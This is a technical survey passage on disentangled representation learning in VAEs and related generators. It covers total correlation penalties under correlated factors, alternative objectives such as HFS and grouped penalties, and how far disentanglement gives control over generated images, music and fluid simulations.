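The result of Simon and colleagues refutes the popular claim that disentanglement without labels can never work, but it does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. When Simon and colleagues write that their result "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result", this is true only of the popular version. Locatello and colleagues allowed any generative model, and their rival code $f(z)$ generally does not preserve the right angles between the factors' effects. Simon and colleagues exclude that code by assumption, which is a precise example of the biases that Locatello and colleagues concluded were necessary.

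How much this helps in practice depends on whether the data satisfy the assumptions. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a factor, not as something to verify in each data set. The theorem then identifies the factors that fit this definition, which may not be the ones a person would choose.

For example, suppose the data show a ball on a field, and the factors are its horizontal and vertical position. Distance and direction from a fixed point would also have perpendicular effects on the ball's position. On a rectangular field, only horizontal and vertical position can take every combination of values, so the theory selects them. If the ball moves by the same rules but stays within the area that a windscreen wiper sweeps, distance and direction can take every combination of values instead, so the theory selects those.

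A model that fits the data with perpendicular effects is not good evidence that the real factors have perpendicular effects. Any small patch of a smooth surface can be covered by many different grids whose lines cross at right angles. If two real factors move the output in directions 60 degrees apart, a flexible model may still find a perpendicular code for most of the data, with curved axes that mix the two factors. The theorem gives no bound on the error when its assumptions hold only approximately, as they do for dSprites.

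## What happens when the true factors depend on one another?

A total correlation (TC) penalty assumes that the true factors are independent. They seldom are outside synthetic data sets. For example, tall people tend to have long feet, and cows usually stand on grass. When factors depend on one another, a code that represents each factor in its own dimension has dependent dimensions too, so the penalty discourages the model from learning it.

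### When the penalty prefers the wrong axes

Suppose a data set of people has two factors, height $a$ and foot length $b$, both standard Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. The code $(a, b)$ is perfectly disentangled. By the formula for Gaussians, its TC is 0.51 nats, so FactorVAE at γ = 35 penalises it by about 18 nats. Now consider the scaled sum and difference:

$$s = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{3.6}}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{0.4}}$$

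The covariance of $a+b$ and $a-b$ is the variance of $a$ minus the variance of $b$, which is zero. Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, $s$ and $d$ are therefore independent, so TC is zero. Each is also a standard Gaussian, so mismatch is zero. The new code loses no information, since $a = 0.95s + 0.32d$ and $b = 0.95s - 0.32d$. Yet neither $s$ nor $d$ is a true factor. Raising $s$ increases both height and foot length, and raising $d$ increases height but reduces foot length.

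Every rotation of $(s, d)$ also has zero TC, so the penalty alone does not single out the sum and difference, but the encoder's diagonal posterior may. If height and foot length have equally strong, perpendicular effects on the image, the principal components are the sum and difference, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and both the penalty and the diagonal posterior favour the wrong axes.

The problem remains even without the extra penalty. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved that a model with a fixed independent prior cannot match correlated data if its code is disentangled. Such a model draws height and foot length separately, so it generates too many tall people with short feet. If each image determines its factors, the smallest possible loss in average log-probability is the TC of the factors, 0.51 nats here. The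 plain VAE objective therefore already slightly favors the entangled code, and FactorVAE at γ = 35 makes this effect 36 times as large.

### Models trained on correlated images

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. They scaled both factors from 0 to 1 and made a combination less likely the further apart its two values were, following a Gaussian curve with standard deviation σ, so a smaller σ gives a stronger correlation. For factors with many values, their σ settings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. The unsupervised part of the study used the same six methods as the 12,000-model study, with six penalty strengths and five seeds for each.

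At the two stronger settings, traversals typically showed two latent dimensions that each changed both correlated factors. One changed them along the line of correlation and the other across it, like the sum and difference in the calculation above.

They also measured how much each pair of factors shares latent dimensions. They used a model that predicts the factors from the latent code to judge how important each dimension is to each factor. A pair's score is the highest importance threshold at which the two factors still share a dimension, so higher scores mean more entanglement. The table shows averages over 180 models.

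| Factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3D Shapes: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and x-position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
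| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and small on the other two data sets, perhaps because models separate the factors in those two less well to begin with. The other pairs of factors hardly change. This helps explain why the usual disentanglement scores, which average over all the factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew.

Träuble and colleagues examined an entangled model trained on 3D Shapes with σ = 0.2. It could reconstruct combinations of size and orientation that never occurred in training, and the codes for these combinations extended the grid formed by the training codes. The model still encoded both factors, but along directions slanted relative to the latent axes.

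That makes a repair possible with labels for only a few images. One can find the two entangled dimensions, fit a linear regression from them to the two factors, and replace the dimensions with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and orientation fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels improved the score only to 0.15 at σ = 0.2 and did not improve it further at σ = 0.4. In effect, the regression restores the dependence that training removed. In the height example, it would turn $(s, d)$ back into $(a, b)$ and raise TC from zero to 0.51 nats.

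The linear repair fails when the correlation spans more than two dimensions, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. Replacing the regression with a small neural network can help in these cases.

Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked even better. β-VAEs trained this way often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score on 3D Shapes, however strong the correlation was. The pairs preserved the correlation, so a correlated factor usually changed only slightly within a pair. These small changes were apparently enough for the model to learn which changes belong together, but the method requires collecting pairs in which every other factor stays fixed.

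### Requiring only that every combination can occur

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replace independence with a weaker requirement. If each dimension can take a value on its own, then every combination of those values must be possible, however rare. A cow on sand, for example, is unlikely but possible. Simon and colleagues use the same full-range condition in their identifiability theorem.

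Their penalty, HFS, works on pairs of dimensions. For each pair it lists every combination of the values in a batch, measures the distance from each combination to the nearest real code, and keeps the largest:

$$\sum_{i<j}\;\max_{u \in Z_i\times Z_j}\;\min_{v\in Z_{ij}}\lVert u-v\rVert$$

Here $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are the batch's values in dimensions $i$ and $j$, and $Z_{ij}$ contains the pairs of values that occur together. The penalty would be zero if all codes shrank to a single point, so a reconstruction term has to keep them apart.

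Suppose two factors range from 0 to 1 and every combination can occur. Their codes fill a square, and the penalty is zero with unlimited data, even if most of the data lie near one diagonal. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond inside a larger box. Each corner of the box is 0.5 from the nearest code, so the penalty rises to 0.5. Unlike TC, this penalty therefore favours the true axes despite the correlation.

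This preference depends on the factors having a limited range. Correlated Gaussians can in principle take every combination of values along any axes, so HFS would not separate height from foot length in the earlier example. Small batches also weaken the preference. In a typical batch of 64 images at σ = 0.2, the two factors never differ by much more than 0.4, so the true code also has two empty corners, each at least 0.4 from the nearest encoded image.

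Roth and colleagues tested up to three correlated pairs of factors at σ = 0.1 (a correlation of about 0.94), and one factor correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2. They scored the models on images whose factors were uncorrelated. The table gives median DCI disentanglement on 3D Shapes over at least ten seeds. "HFS" listed by itself means the model has no KL term or TC penalty.

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
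|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| HFS | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| β-VAE + HFS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| β-TCVAE + HFS | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Adding HFS improves both β-VAE and β-TCVAE in every column. HFS alone is not clearly a replacement for a TC penalty, because β-TCVAE does better with two correlated pairs and when one factor is correlated with all the others. β-TCVAE also does better on dSprites with one correlated pair, scoring 0.24 to HFS's 0.14. The combined methods have an extra weight to tune, which may account for part of their lead.

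The results on MPI3D are the clearest evidence against the older penalties. Tuning on that dataset set the weights on the KL and TC terms to zero, leaving only HFS. With one correlated pair of factors, HFS alone scored 0.28, compared with 0.21 for β-TCVAE. But no method performed well under heavy correlation. With three correlated pairs, HFS scored 0.14 on MPI3D, and the best result on 3D Shapes was about 0.52.

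### Independence between groups of dimensions

A different compromise is to let some dimensions depend on one another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, divide the code into groups $z_1, \dots, z_G$ and penalise only the dependence between groups:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{g=1}^{G} q(z_g)\Big)$$

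This quantity equals TC when each group has one dimension, and it is always zero when there is only one group. TC is this quantity plus the TC inside each group, and the method, PDisVAE, leaves out that within-group TC. The three-coin example shows that checking dimensions two at a time would not be enough to ensure that groups are independent.

If height and foot length share a group, the code $(a, b)$ no longer incurs a penalty, but neither does $(s, d)$ or any other mixture within the group. Grouping therefore stops the method from favouring the wrong axes but doesn't help it find the right ones.

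Li and colleagues made 805 images of a square in five sizes, leaving out positions in the top middle and bottom middle of the frame. This made horizontal and vertical position depend on each other, while size was independent of both. PDisVAE, given two groups of two latent dimensions, put position in one group and size in the other. β-TCVAE mixed size and position in both pairs of dimensions.

One experiment on celebrity portraits compared different groupings of twelve latent dimensions. When all twelve were separate, background colour had only one dimension, so it could vary only along a single curve through the range of colours. A group of two or three dimensions covered a wider range. With only four groups, face colour and hair colour shared a group. These results come from judging traversals by eye.

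The drawback is that the user must choose the number and size of the groups. In recordings from a mouse's brain, a model with four groups merged signals from different regions, while one with twelve split a single oscillation between two groups. Li and colleagues preferred six after comparing the results, but acknowledge that users may have little guidance for this choice.

### Learning from recombined images

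Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, also start from the idea that any combination of factor values should be possible, but they apply it to the decoded images. Training works as follows:

1. Encode two images into ten parts each. Each part is a short vector, not a single number.
2. Build a new code by taking each part from one image or the other at random.
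3. Decode it and use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to push the result towards realistic images.
4. Encode the result again and require the new code to match the mixed one more closely than it matches the codes of other images. Otherwise the decoder could draw any realistic picture and ignore the code.

Suppose two factors range from 0 to 1, and the code holds their sum and difference. An image with factors (1, 1) has the code (2, 0), and one with factors (0, 1) has the code (1, −1). Combining the first code's sum with the second's difference gives (2, −1), which would require factors of 0.5 and 1.5. No such image exists, so training can penalize the sum-and-difference code.

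On 3D Shapes, the method's DCI disentanglement score averaged 0.84 over ten runs, compared with 0.72 for the next-best method and 0.61 for both FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. On MPI3D, it scored 0.46 and β-TCVAE scored 0.24. The method's decoder is also much more powerful than a VAE's, so its ablation is a fairer test than these comparisons. On 3D Shapes, the score was 0.18 without steps 3 and 4, 0.22 with realism alone, 0.60 with consistency alone and 0.89 with both.

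The factors in these data sets are independent, so the scores do not measure how the method handles correlation. With correlated factors, the realism loss could favour the same wrong axes as a TC penalty, because step 3 rewards probable images, not merely possible ones, and the diffusion model learns what is probable from the same training data. In the height example, recombining $s$ and $d$ reproduces the training distribution exactly, while recombining $a$ and $b$ produces many people with unusual proportions. If the loss were based on the exact log-probability of the factors, the average log-probability would be 1.78 nats lower when recombining $a$ and $b$ than when recombining $s$ and $d$.

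The method also needs a separately trained diffusion model and has no theoretical guarantee. Users must know in advance what kind of factor they want. For example, a rule suited to objects, which may change places, reduced the score on 3D Shapes from 0.89 to 0.13.

### Conditional independence and hidden correlations

Labels make it possible to specify more exactly which dependence a code should keep. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even full supervision cannot put correlated factors into independent parts of a code. If one part determines height and another determines foot length, the two parts must share at least as much information as the factors do, which is 0.51 nats. The paper instead proposes conditional independence, which means that among images with the same value of a factor, the part for that factor should reveal nothing about the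 others. Among pictures of cows, for example, the animal part should not indicate whether the background is grass or sand.

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, point out that requiring conditional independence can still be too strict. Suppose a code should record whether a digit is even, and most 8s in the training images are red while most 4s are green. Among even digits, knowing which digit it is then helps predict the colour. Conditional independence therefore forces the code to discard the digit's identity, even though that information helps in recognising that the digit is even.

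CoDID conditions on subgroups of the data, called modes, and enforces independence within each one. The modes have no labels, so it alternates between clustering the codes to find them and disentangling the codes. Errors in one step can worsen the other. For example, if a cluster mixes red 8s with green 4s, enforcing independence inside it erases the difference between them. CoDID therefore learns weights that weaken the independence requirement, and uses them to decide which clusters to split.

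In one test, models learned to classify coloured digits as odd or even and were then tested on images with the correlations reversed. Ordinary supervised training reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for a method that enforced independence, 58.5% for one that enforced conditional independence without modes, 66.5% for HFS and 85.2% for CoDID. Across seven data sets, CoDID beat the best alternative on each by an average of 7.8 percentage points. The results suggest that enforcing the wrong kind of independence can be worse than enforcing none. However, they cover the prediction of one labelled attribute, and CoDID cannot replace a TC penalty on unlabelled data. CoDID also had the most parameters of the methods compared and one of the longest training times.

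### Age and grey hair

These replacements rest on different ideas of what a correct code would be. Li and colleagues consider dependent properties inseparable and would keep them in a group. Träuble and colleagues would separate them, because a correlation may not hold in another population and because a good model should be able to represent a change in one property alone. They also note that the right answer depends on how the correlation arises.

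Foot length and height are correlated partly because both depend on age and sex, but lengthening someone's feet would not make them taller. A representation that lets us change one without the other needs a separate dimension for each, and those dimensions will be correlated. A total-correlation penalty is therefore the wrong objective here, because it pushes the dimensions toward independence.

Age and grey hair differ because one causes the other. Suppose greyness is $g = 0.8a + 0.6e$, where $a$ is age and $e$ stands for everything else that affects hair colour, such as genes and dye. All the variables are standard Gaussians, and $a$ and $e$ are independent. Several codes hold the same information:

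| Code | TC (nats) | Effect of raising the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Age, greyness | 0.51 | The person ages and their hair stays the same |
| Age, greyness for their age | 0 | The person ages and their hair turns greyer |
| Greyness, age for their greyness | 0 | The hair turns greyer and the person ages |
| Scaled sum and difference | 0 | Age and greyness rise together |

The second code is arguably the correct one. Its first dimension changes apparent age and hair colour together, as ageing does, and its second changes hair colour alone, as dye does. Independence is a reasonable target for the separate causes, $a$ and $e$, unless they share a common cause, but not for the two visible properties. Someone who wants to make the sitter in a portrait look older without changing their hair colour still needs the first code.

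Even when the second code is the right one, TC cannot identify it from these data, because the third code also has zero TC. Yet the third code implies that bleaching someone's hair would make them older. The last three codes are rotations or reflections of one another, which no measure of independence can distinguish when the variables are Gaussian. HFS does not identify the right code either, because it assumes that every combination of factor values occurs, and real data contain practically no grey-haired five-year-olds.

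Pairs of photographs could separate the two causes. Photographs of a person before and after dyeing their hair differ only in $e$, while photographs of the same person taken twenty years apart differ mainly in $a$. Both age and greyness change in the second pair, so a method that assumes only one visible property changes would give the wrong interpretation.

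## How much control over generated output does it give?

Most disentanglement scores check whether the encoder's codes follow the known factors. Editing an image or a melody also requires a decoder that turns a change in one latent dimension into the intended change in the output. *Is Disentanglement enough?* (Pati and Lerch, 2021) defines control as the ability to change properties of the output selectively, independently and predictably.

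### Measuring the output

Their test counts intended and unintended changes:

1. Encode an example and pick one latent dimension.
2. Set that dimension to six evenly spaced values across the range it takes in real data, hold the others fixed, and decode each result.
3. Measure every property of the six outputs and count how many outputs differ from the original in that property.
4. Average the counts over many examples, and repeat for the other dimensions.

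The table illustrates this test with invented figures for three dimensions of a VAE trained on dSprites. The highest possible count is 6.

| Dimension moved | x-position | y-position | Scale | Orientation | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Dimension 1 controls horizontal position well. Dimension 2 controls scale, but it also changes shape half as often as it changes scale. Changing dimension 3 has almost no effect on the output.

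Pati and Lerch divide each row by its largest entry, which would give dimension 3 the values 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 0.6. Dimension 3 would then look like a working but imprecise control for orientation, so the raw counts are worth keeping. The counts also leave out the size and order of the changes, so they are little help in judging whether a control is predictable.

Their experiment used two-bar melodies that a program composed from nine properties, such as the scale, the rhythm of each bar and the direction of each chord's arpeggio. They compared a β-VAE with three VAEs that use labels to tie each property to its own latent dimension. Each result is an average over 1,024 melodies and three random seeds.

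The three labelled methods had similar disentanglement scores, but AR-VAE caused more unintended changes than the other two. The β-VAE did worst. Its β was only 0.2, a weaker penalty than a plain VAE's, so this result is weak evidence about methods that penalise total correlation (TC).

Plots of the decoders' output showed other failures. In one labelled model, I-VAE, moving the rhythm dimension produced only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms, and in a different order from the encoder's. In AR-VAE, moving the scale dimension did not change the scale. Some codes also produced melodies in no recognisable scale. When Pati and Lerch decoded 10,000 sampled codes, the properties had valid values 54% of the time for the best method and 24% for AR-VAE. Although the encoders had separated the properties well, the decoders had not learned to turn much of the latent space into valid melodies.

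### What independence contributes

Independence can reduce the risk of decoding an unfamiliar code. Suppose an edit replaces $z_j$ with a value drawn from that dimension's distribution over the data set, and leaves the other dimensions, $z_{-j}$, as they were. The difference between the original codes and the edited ones is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,q(z_j)\,q(z_{-j})\big) = I(z_j;z_{-j}) \le \mathrm{TC}(z)$$

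If TC is zero, the edited codes have exactly the same distribution as the codes the decoder saw in training. This is an advantage over an ordinary autoencoder, where changing one number may produce a code unlike any in the data. However, zero TC does not determine what the edit will change, because a rotated code can also have zero TC while each of its dimensions mixes two factors.

A TC-penalised VAE may also produce blurred output. Surplus dimensions control nothing, and no dimension can control a property that training has dropped from the code.

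The latent dimensions that do control the output are also unlabeled. *Deep Music Analogy Via Latent Representation Disentanglement* (2019) points out that users of unsupervised methods cannot define in advance what the parts of a code mean and have to find out through traversals. They may have to repeat this whenever they retrain the model with a new seed.

### Combinations missing from training

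A user who has separate controls for shape and position will expect to combine them freely, even if the training data never did. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing some images from dSprites and asking trained models to reconstruct them. They used three levels of difficulty:

- **One small block.** They divided each factor's values into three bins, which gives 243 combinations of bins, and removed one. It contained small ellipses in the bottom right corner, within a third of the possible orientations.
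- **A whole range.** They removed every square from the right half of the frame. The models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- **New values.** They removed every shape from the right half, so the models had to extrapolate.

Montero and colleagues trained a plain VAE, β-VAE at two penalty strengths and FactorVAE at three. They trained each with three seeds and reported the most disentangled run. They also trained a decoder that received the true factors, so a poor latent code could not explain its results.

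All the models could reconstruct the small block, whatever their disentanglement score, and all failed on the other two tests. For a square on the right, the more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. The decoder with the true factors had a lower reconstruction error but also failed to draw the missing squares. Similarly, when the 3D Shapes training set had no oblong objects in certain colours, the models replaced them with combinations it did contain.

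The argument about familiar codes fails in the example with missing squares, because removing those squares makes shape and position dependent. The true factors then have a TC of only 0.12 nats, but if a user moves a square to a horizontal position drawn at random from the remaining images, the decoder receives an unseen combination 40% of the time.

Reconstruction may do little to make a decoder learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues tried a task that requires it. The model received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. The table gives the disentanglement score and the negative log-likelihood of the correct output (lower is better).

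| Removed from training | Disentanglement | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small block | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A whole range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| New values | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The task produced highly disentangled codes without any extra penalty, but the model still confused shapes in combinations it had not seen.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports a similar weakness in the codes themselves. It tested whether classifiers trained on VAE codes could recognise new combinations of shape and size. On dSprites and MPI3D, they were essentially no better than guessing. On 3D Shapes, some models reached nearly 30% on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy 100%. The same classifiers did well on new images of familiar combinations.

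### Does each factor need more than one number?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*. They modified FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and SAE, a structured autoencoder, to represent each factor with a short vector instead of a single number. They also made a single-number version of VCT, a transformer that already used vectors.

Each model trained on a random tenth of the images. Simple linear models then learned to predict the factors from the codes of 500 labelled images, and Yang and colleagues tested them on the unseen combinations. They ran every method 15 times, with three random splits of the data and five seeds. These are the average results on 3D Shapes, with the single-number version first and the vector version second:

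| Method | DCI disentanglement | $R^2$ for predicted values | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 → 0.31 | 0.45 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.98 |
| SAE | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| VCT | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.80 |

Vectors made the factors much easier to predict for every method. Much of the gain probably comes from letting more information through, since a plain autoencoder also improved when its code became larger. Giving the linear models more inputs does not explain the gain, because repeating each number of an ordinary code had no effect. Better disentanglement does not explain it either, since β-TCVAE's disentanglement score fell by half while its accuracy doubled.

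The test is also easier than one that removes a whole range from the training data. 3D Shapes has 40 pairings of object hue and shape, and a random tenth of the data contains about 1,200 images of each. Although the six-factor combinations in the test were new, every pair of values in them had appeared in training. The results therefore do not contradict those of Montero and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues predicted factors from codes but did not score edited images, so their results don't measure control over generated output. A vector is also a less convenient control than a single number, because the user has to know which direction to change it in.

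### Why a perfect code can still fail

Separating the factors in the code does not keep them separate inside the decoder. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network that draws one soft spot at given coordinates. Its inputs represented $x$ and $y$ separately, and its training images had spots in every row and column but none in a central square.

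When given coordinates in that region, the network drew several spots instead of one. It had apparently memorised the training images, and for a new pair of coordinates it added together images with the right $x$ and images with the right $y$. Measurements of the decoder's layers showed that the two coordinates became more mixed closer to the output.

Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One turns each coordinate into its own image-sized pattern at the start of the network, with a penalty that keeps the patterns simple. The other adds training images that show one coordinate at a time, as a vertical stripe for $x$ or a horizontal stripe for $y$. After training on stripes alone, the network drew a cross when given both coordinates. After further training on a small number of ordinary spots, it drew only the point where the stripes meet.

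The stripes also reduced the amount of data the network needed. Without them, the number of training images needed grew with the cube of the image's width, so doubling the width required about eight times as many images, compared with about twice as many with the stripes.

This remedy depends on drawing one factor alone, which is simple for a coordinate but impossible for size, because any picture of size must also include a shape. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is a toy and do not claim that their methods will work everywhere. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, describe disentangled models' ability to handle new combinations of factors as extremely limited, and contrast them with models that give each object in a scene its own code. As recently as August 2026, *TPR-Attention for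 Combinatorial Generalization* called the relationship between disentanglement and handling new combinations unclear, and identified interacting factors as the hard case.

### Stronger generators

Researchers have also tried similar constraints on generators that produce sharper images than VAEs. In 2020, William Peebles and colleagues introduced the Hessian penalty for GANs. It discourages the effect of one input dimension from depending on the value of another. They measured image quality and how smoothly the images changed along paths through the latent space.

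The penalty has to stay mild. If it were exactly zero for every pixel, the generator would have the form

$$G(z) = \sum_j g_j(z_j)$$

so each image would be a sum of separate pictures, one per dimension. Such a generator could draw the cross in the previous example but not the spot. In 2021, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues proposed a different constraint for GANs, which asks only that the dimensions have perpendicular effects on the output. It allows a spot to move in both directions, but it shares the weakness of the diagonal posterior: perpendicular effects do not always belong to the real factors.

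Tao Yang and colleagues introduced DisDiff in 2023. It adds a separate code for each factor to a pretrained diffusion model and reduces an estimate of the mutual information between the codes. They evaluated it with the FactorVAE score and DCI, which test the codes but not the side effects of an edit.

A system can also use a VAE to learn the code and a stronger model to produce the output. In *Disentanglement of Variations with Multimodal Generative Modeling*, Zhang, Shen and Wang (2026) did this for photographs of birds. Their VAE's images were blurred but had the right colours and showed the bird facing the right way, and a separately trained diffusion model used them as a guide to produce sharp ones. The final images had a better quality score than those from an earlier model with the same kind of second stage (an FID of 64 against 70, where lower is better). They also matched their captions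 slightly better, at 0.72 against 0.69, with real images at 0.76. Neither score measures whether the second stage preserves the direction the bird faces. In a two-stage system, the control test has to use the final output, because the stronger model may undo an edit or make other changes.

### Separating what two sources share

Zhang and colleagues' model, IDMVAE, divides the code into a shared part, for what several views of the same thing have in common, and a private part for each view. A photograph of a bird and its caption both convey the species, for example, but only the photograph shows which way the bird is facing. The researchers did not try to give every factor its own dimension.

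Training adds two objectives to an existing multi-view VAE. The first increases the mutual information between the shared codes of different views. For the second, the model combines the shared code of one example with the private code of another, decodes the result, encodes it again, and is trained to recover both original codes. This discourages the shared and private codes from storing the same information.

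In one test of control over groups of dimensions, each example consisted of five images that shared a digit but had different backgrounds. The digit's position in one of four quadrants was private to each image. Zhang and colleagues kept one part of an image's code, drew the other part at random, and used classifiers to check which features remained in the new image. The table compares the version of IDMVAE with a learned diffusion prior to MMVAE+, the model it extends.

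| Edit | Property preserved | Ideal | MMVAE+ | IDMVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep shared part, redraw private part | Digit | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Keep shared part, redraw private part | Quadrant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Keep private part, redraw shared part | Digit | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Keep private part, redraw shared part | Quadrant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MMVAE+ had stored the digit almost entirely in the wrong part of the code, while IDMVAE's results were close to ideal. In the IDMVAE version without the diffusion prior, the shared part preserved the digit at a rate of 0.90. Removing the first new loss term lowered that rate to 0.10, and removing the second instead lowered it to 0.67.

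The separation was less complete on the bird photographs. A linear classifier correctly predicted the bird's category from the private codes 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The method also doesn't separate the dimensions within each part, as a TC penalty aims to, but the user knows beforehand what kind of information each part should contain.

### Voices, instruments and fluids

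Audio can be separated in a similar way, into what someone says or plays and the sound of the voice or instrument. In 2021, Disong Wang and colleagues presented VQMIVC, which encodes speech content, speaker and pitch separately and trains the encoders to minimise an estimate of the mutual information between these codes. Replacing the speaker code makes one person's sentence sound as if another person said it. They reported more natural speech and a closer match to the target voice than earlier systems that need only one recording of the new speaker.

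A good match to the target does not prove that the codes are separate. In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) examined three music models that use no labels and are meant to separate timbre (the sound of the instrument) from structure, such as notes and tempo. They retrained the models on the same 145-hour collection and tested how well simple classifiers could recover musical properties from one code, and then from both. If adding the second code improves recovery, that code contains information that belongs in the first.

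In the SS-VQ-VAE model, the structure code alone was enough to identify the chord type 46% of the time, and adding the timbre code changed this by 31 percentage points. The timbre code therefore held a lot of harmonic information, so using it to change the instrument could also change the chords. The timbre codes in all three models also contained information about tempo.

The test can miss instrument information that leaks into the structure code. SS-VQ-VAE's timbre code alone identified the instrument 98% of the time, so adding the structure code could improve accuracy by at most 2 points, even if that code also contained the instrument. AFTER, another of the models, gives clearer evidence that training can reduce leakage. Adding its structure code changed instrument accuracy by 7 points when the model was trained with an adversarial loss meant to keep the codes apart, compared with 15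 points without that loss.

In *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces Using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations*, Vishwasrao, Giral and colleagues (2026) used a β-TCVAE in a system for studying fluid flow past two cylinders, one behind the other. Simulations at 28 cylinder spacings supplied 89,614 snapshots of velocity and pressure. The β-TCVAE, with weights of 0 on information, 15 on TC and 1 on mismatch, compressed each snapshot from 98,304 numbers to a two-number code. A diffusion model then learned to generate sequences of these codes for any requested spacing, and the decoder turned them into flows.

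Software agents based on a language model used this system in place of new simulations. They evaluated 1,600 combinations of cylinder spacing and measuring position, covering 41 spacings. They found that the loss of momentum in the wake peaks about 1.2 cylinder diameters before the centre of the second cylinder, whatever the spacing. The generated flows generally agreed with simulations at spacings held out from training. To test control, the system checked whether the cylinders in each generated flow were at the requested positions and rejected the flow if they were not.

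However, the control was the labelled spacing, and the agents never changed a latent dimension themselves. The experiment shows that a β-TCVAE can provide a very compact code for a second model, but not that the TC penalty was needed, because agreement with simulations does not test whether the two dimensions represent separate factors.

### Prompts, labels and learned directions

Most people now control generative models with text. They do not have to search for the right latent dimension, but they can control only properties that they can describe and that the training captions mention. For music, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues note that text does not enforce order or structure over time and does not capture the lower-level properties that musicians may want to set precisely.

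Labels give more exact control. In the fluid system, the user could request a spacing of 7.5 diameters, whereas an unlabelled latent dimension would have no units, and increasing it might either widen or narrow the spacing. Labels also helped in Pati and Lerch's music experiment, where three labelled VAEs reconstructed over 90% of each melody correctly, compared with about 50% for unsupervised methods in earlier tests. A hundred or so labelled images may be enough to correct an unsupervised code, as with the correlated factors in the previous section.

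Learned editing directions need less labelling and work with large existing generators. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced concept sliders in 2023. Each is a small addition to a diffusion model's weights that strengthens or weakens one property, which the user specifies with prompts or pairs of images. In 2025, Gandikota and others presented SliderSpace, which finds many such directions from a single prompt without the user specifying the properties. It therefore offers much of what an unsupervised code is meant to provide, with far better images, though a person still has to inspect and name each direction.

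An unsupervised independent code is still useful when these alternatives are unavailable, which is most likely with scientific measurements, where there may be no captions, large pretrained generator or list of factors. The data should have a few factors that vary roughly independently, and the user should be able to train several models and inspect their traversals. If the user can already name and measure the property they want to control, training with that label is usually better. In either case, a table of intended and unintended changes, measured on the decoded output, is a better guide to control than a disentanglement score.

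## Does it help people understand a model?

Understanding a model can mean two things. Someone with a collection of images may want a short, readable description of how the images vary, which a latent code can provide. Someone else may want to know how an already trained network, such as a language model, arrives at its answers. Researchers designed total correlation (TC) penalties for the first purpose. For the second, they mostly use other methods, which share several problems with TC-penalised models.

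### Rebuilding images with sliders

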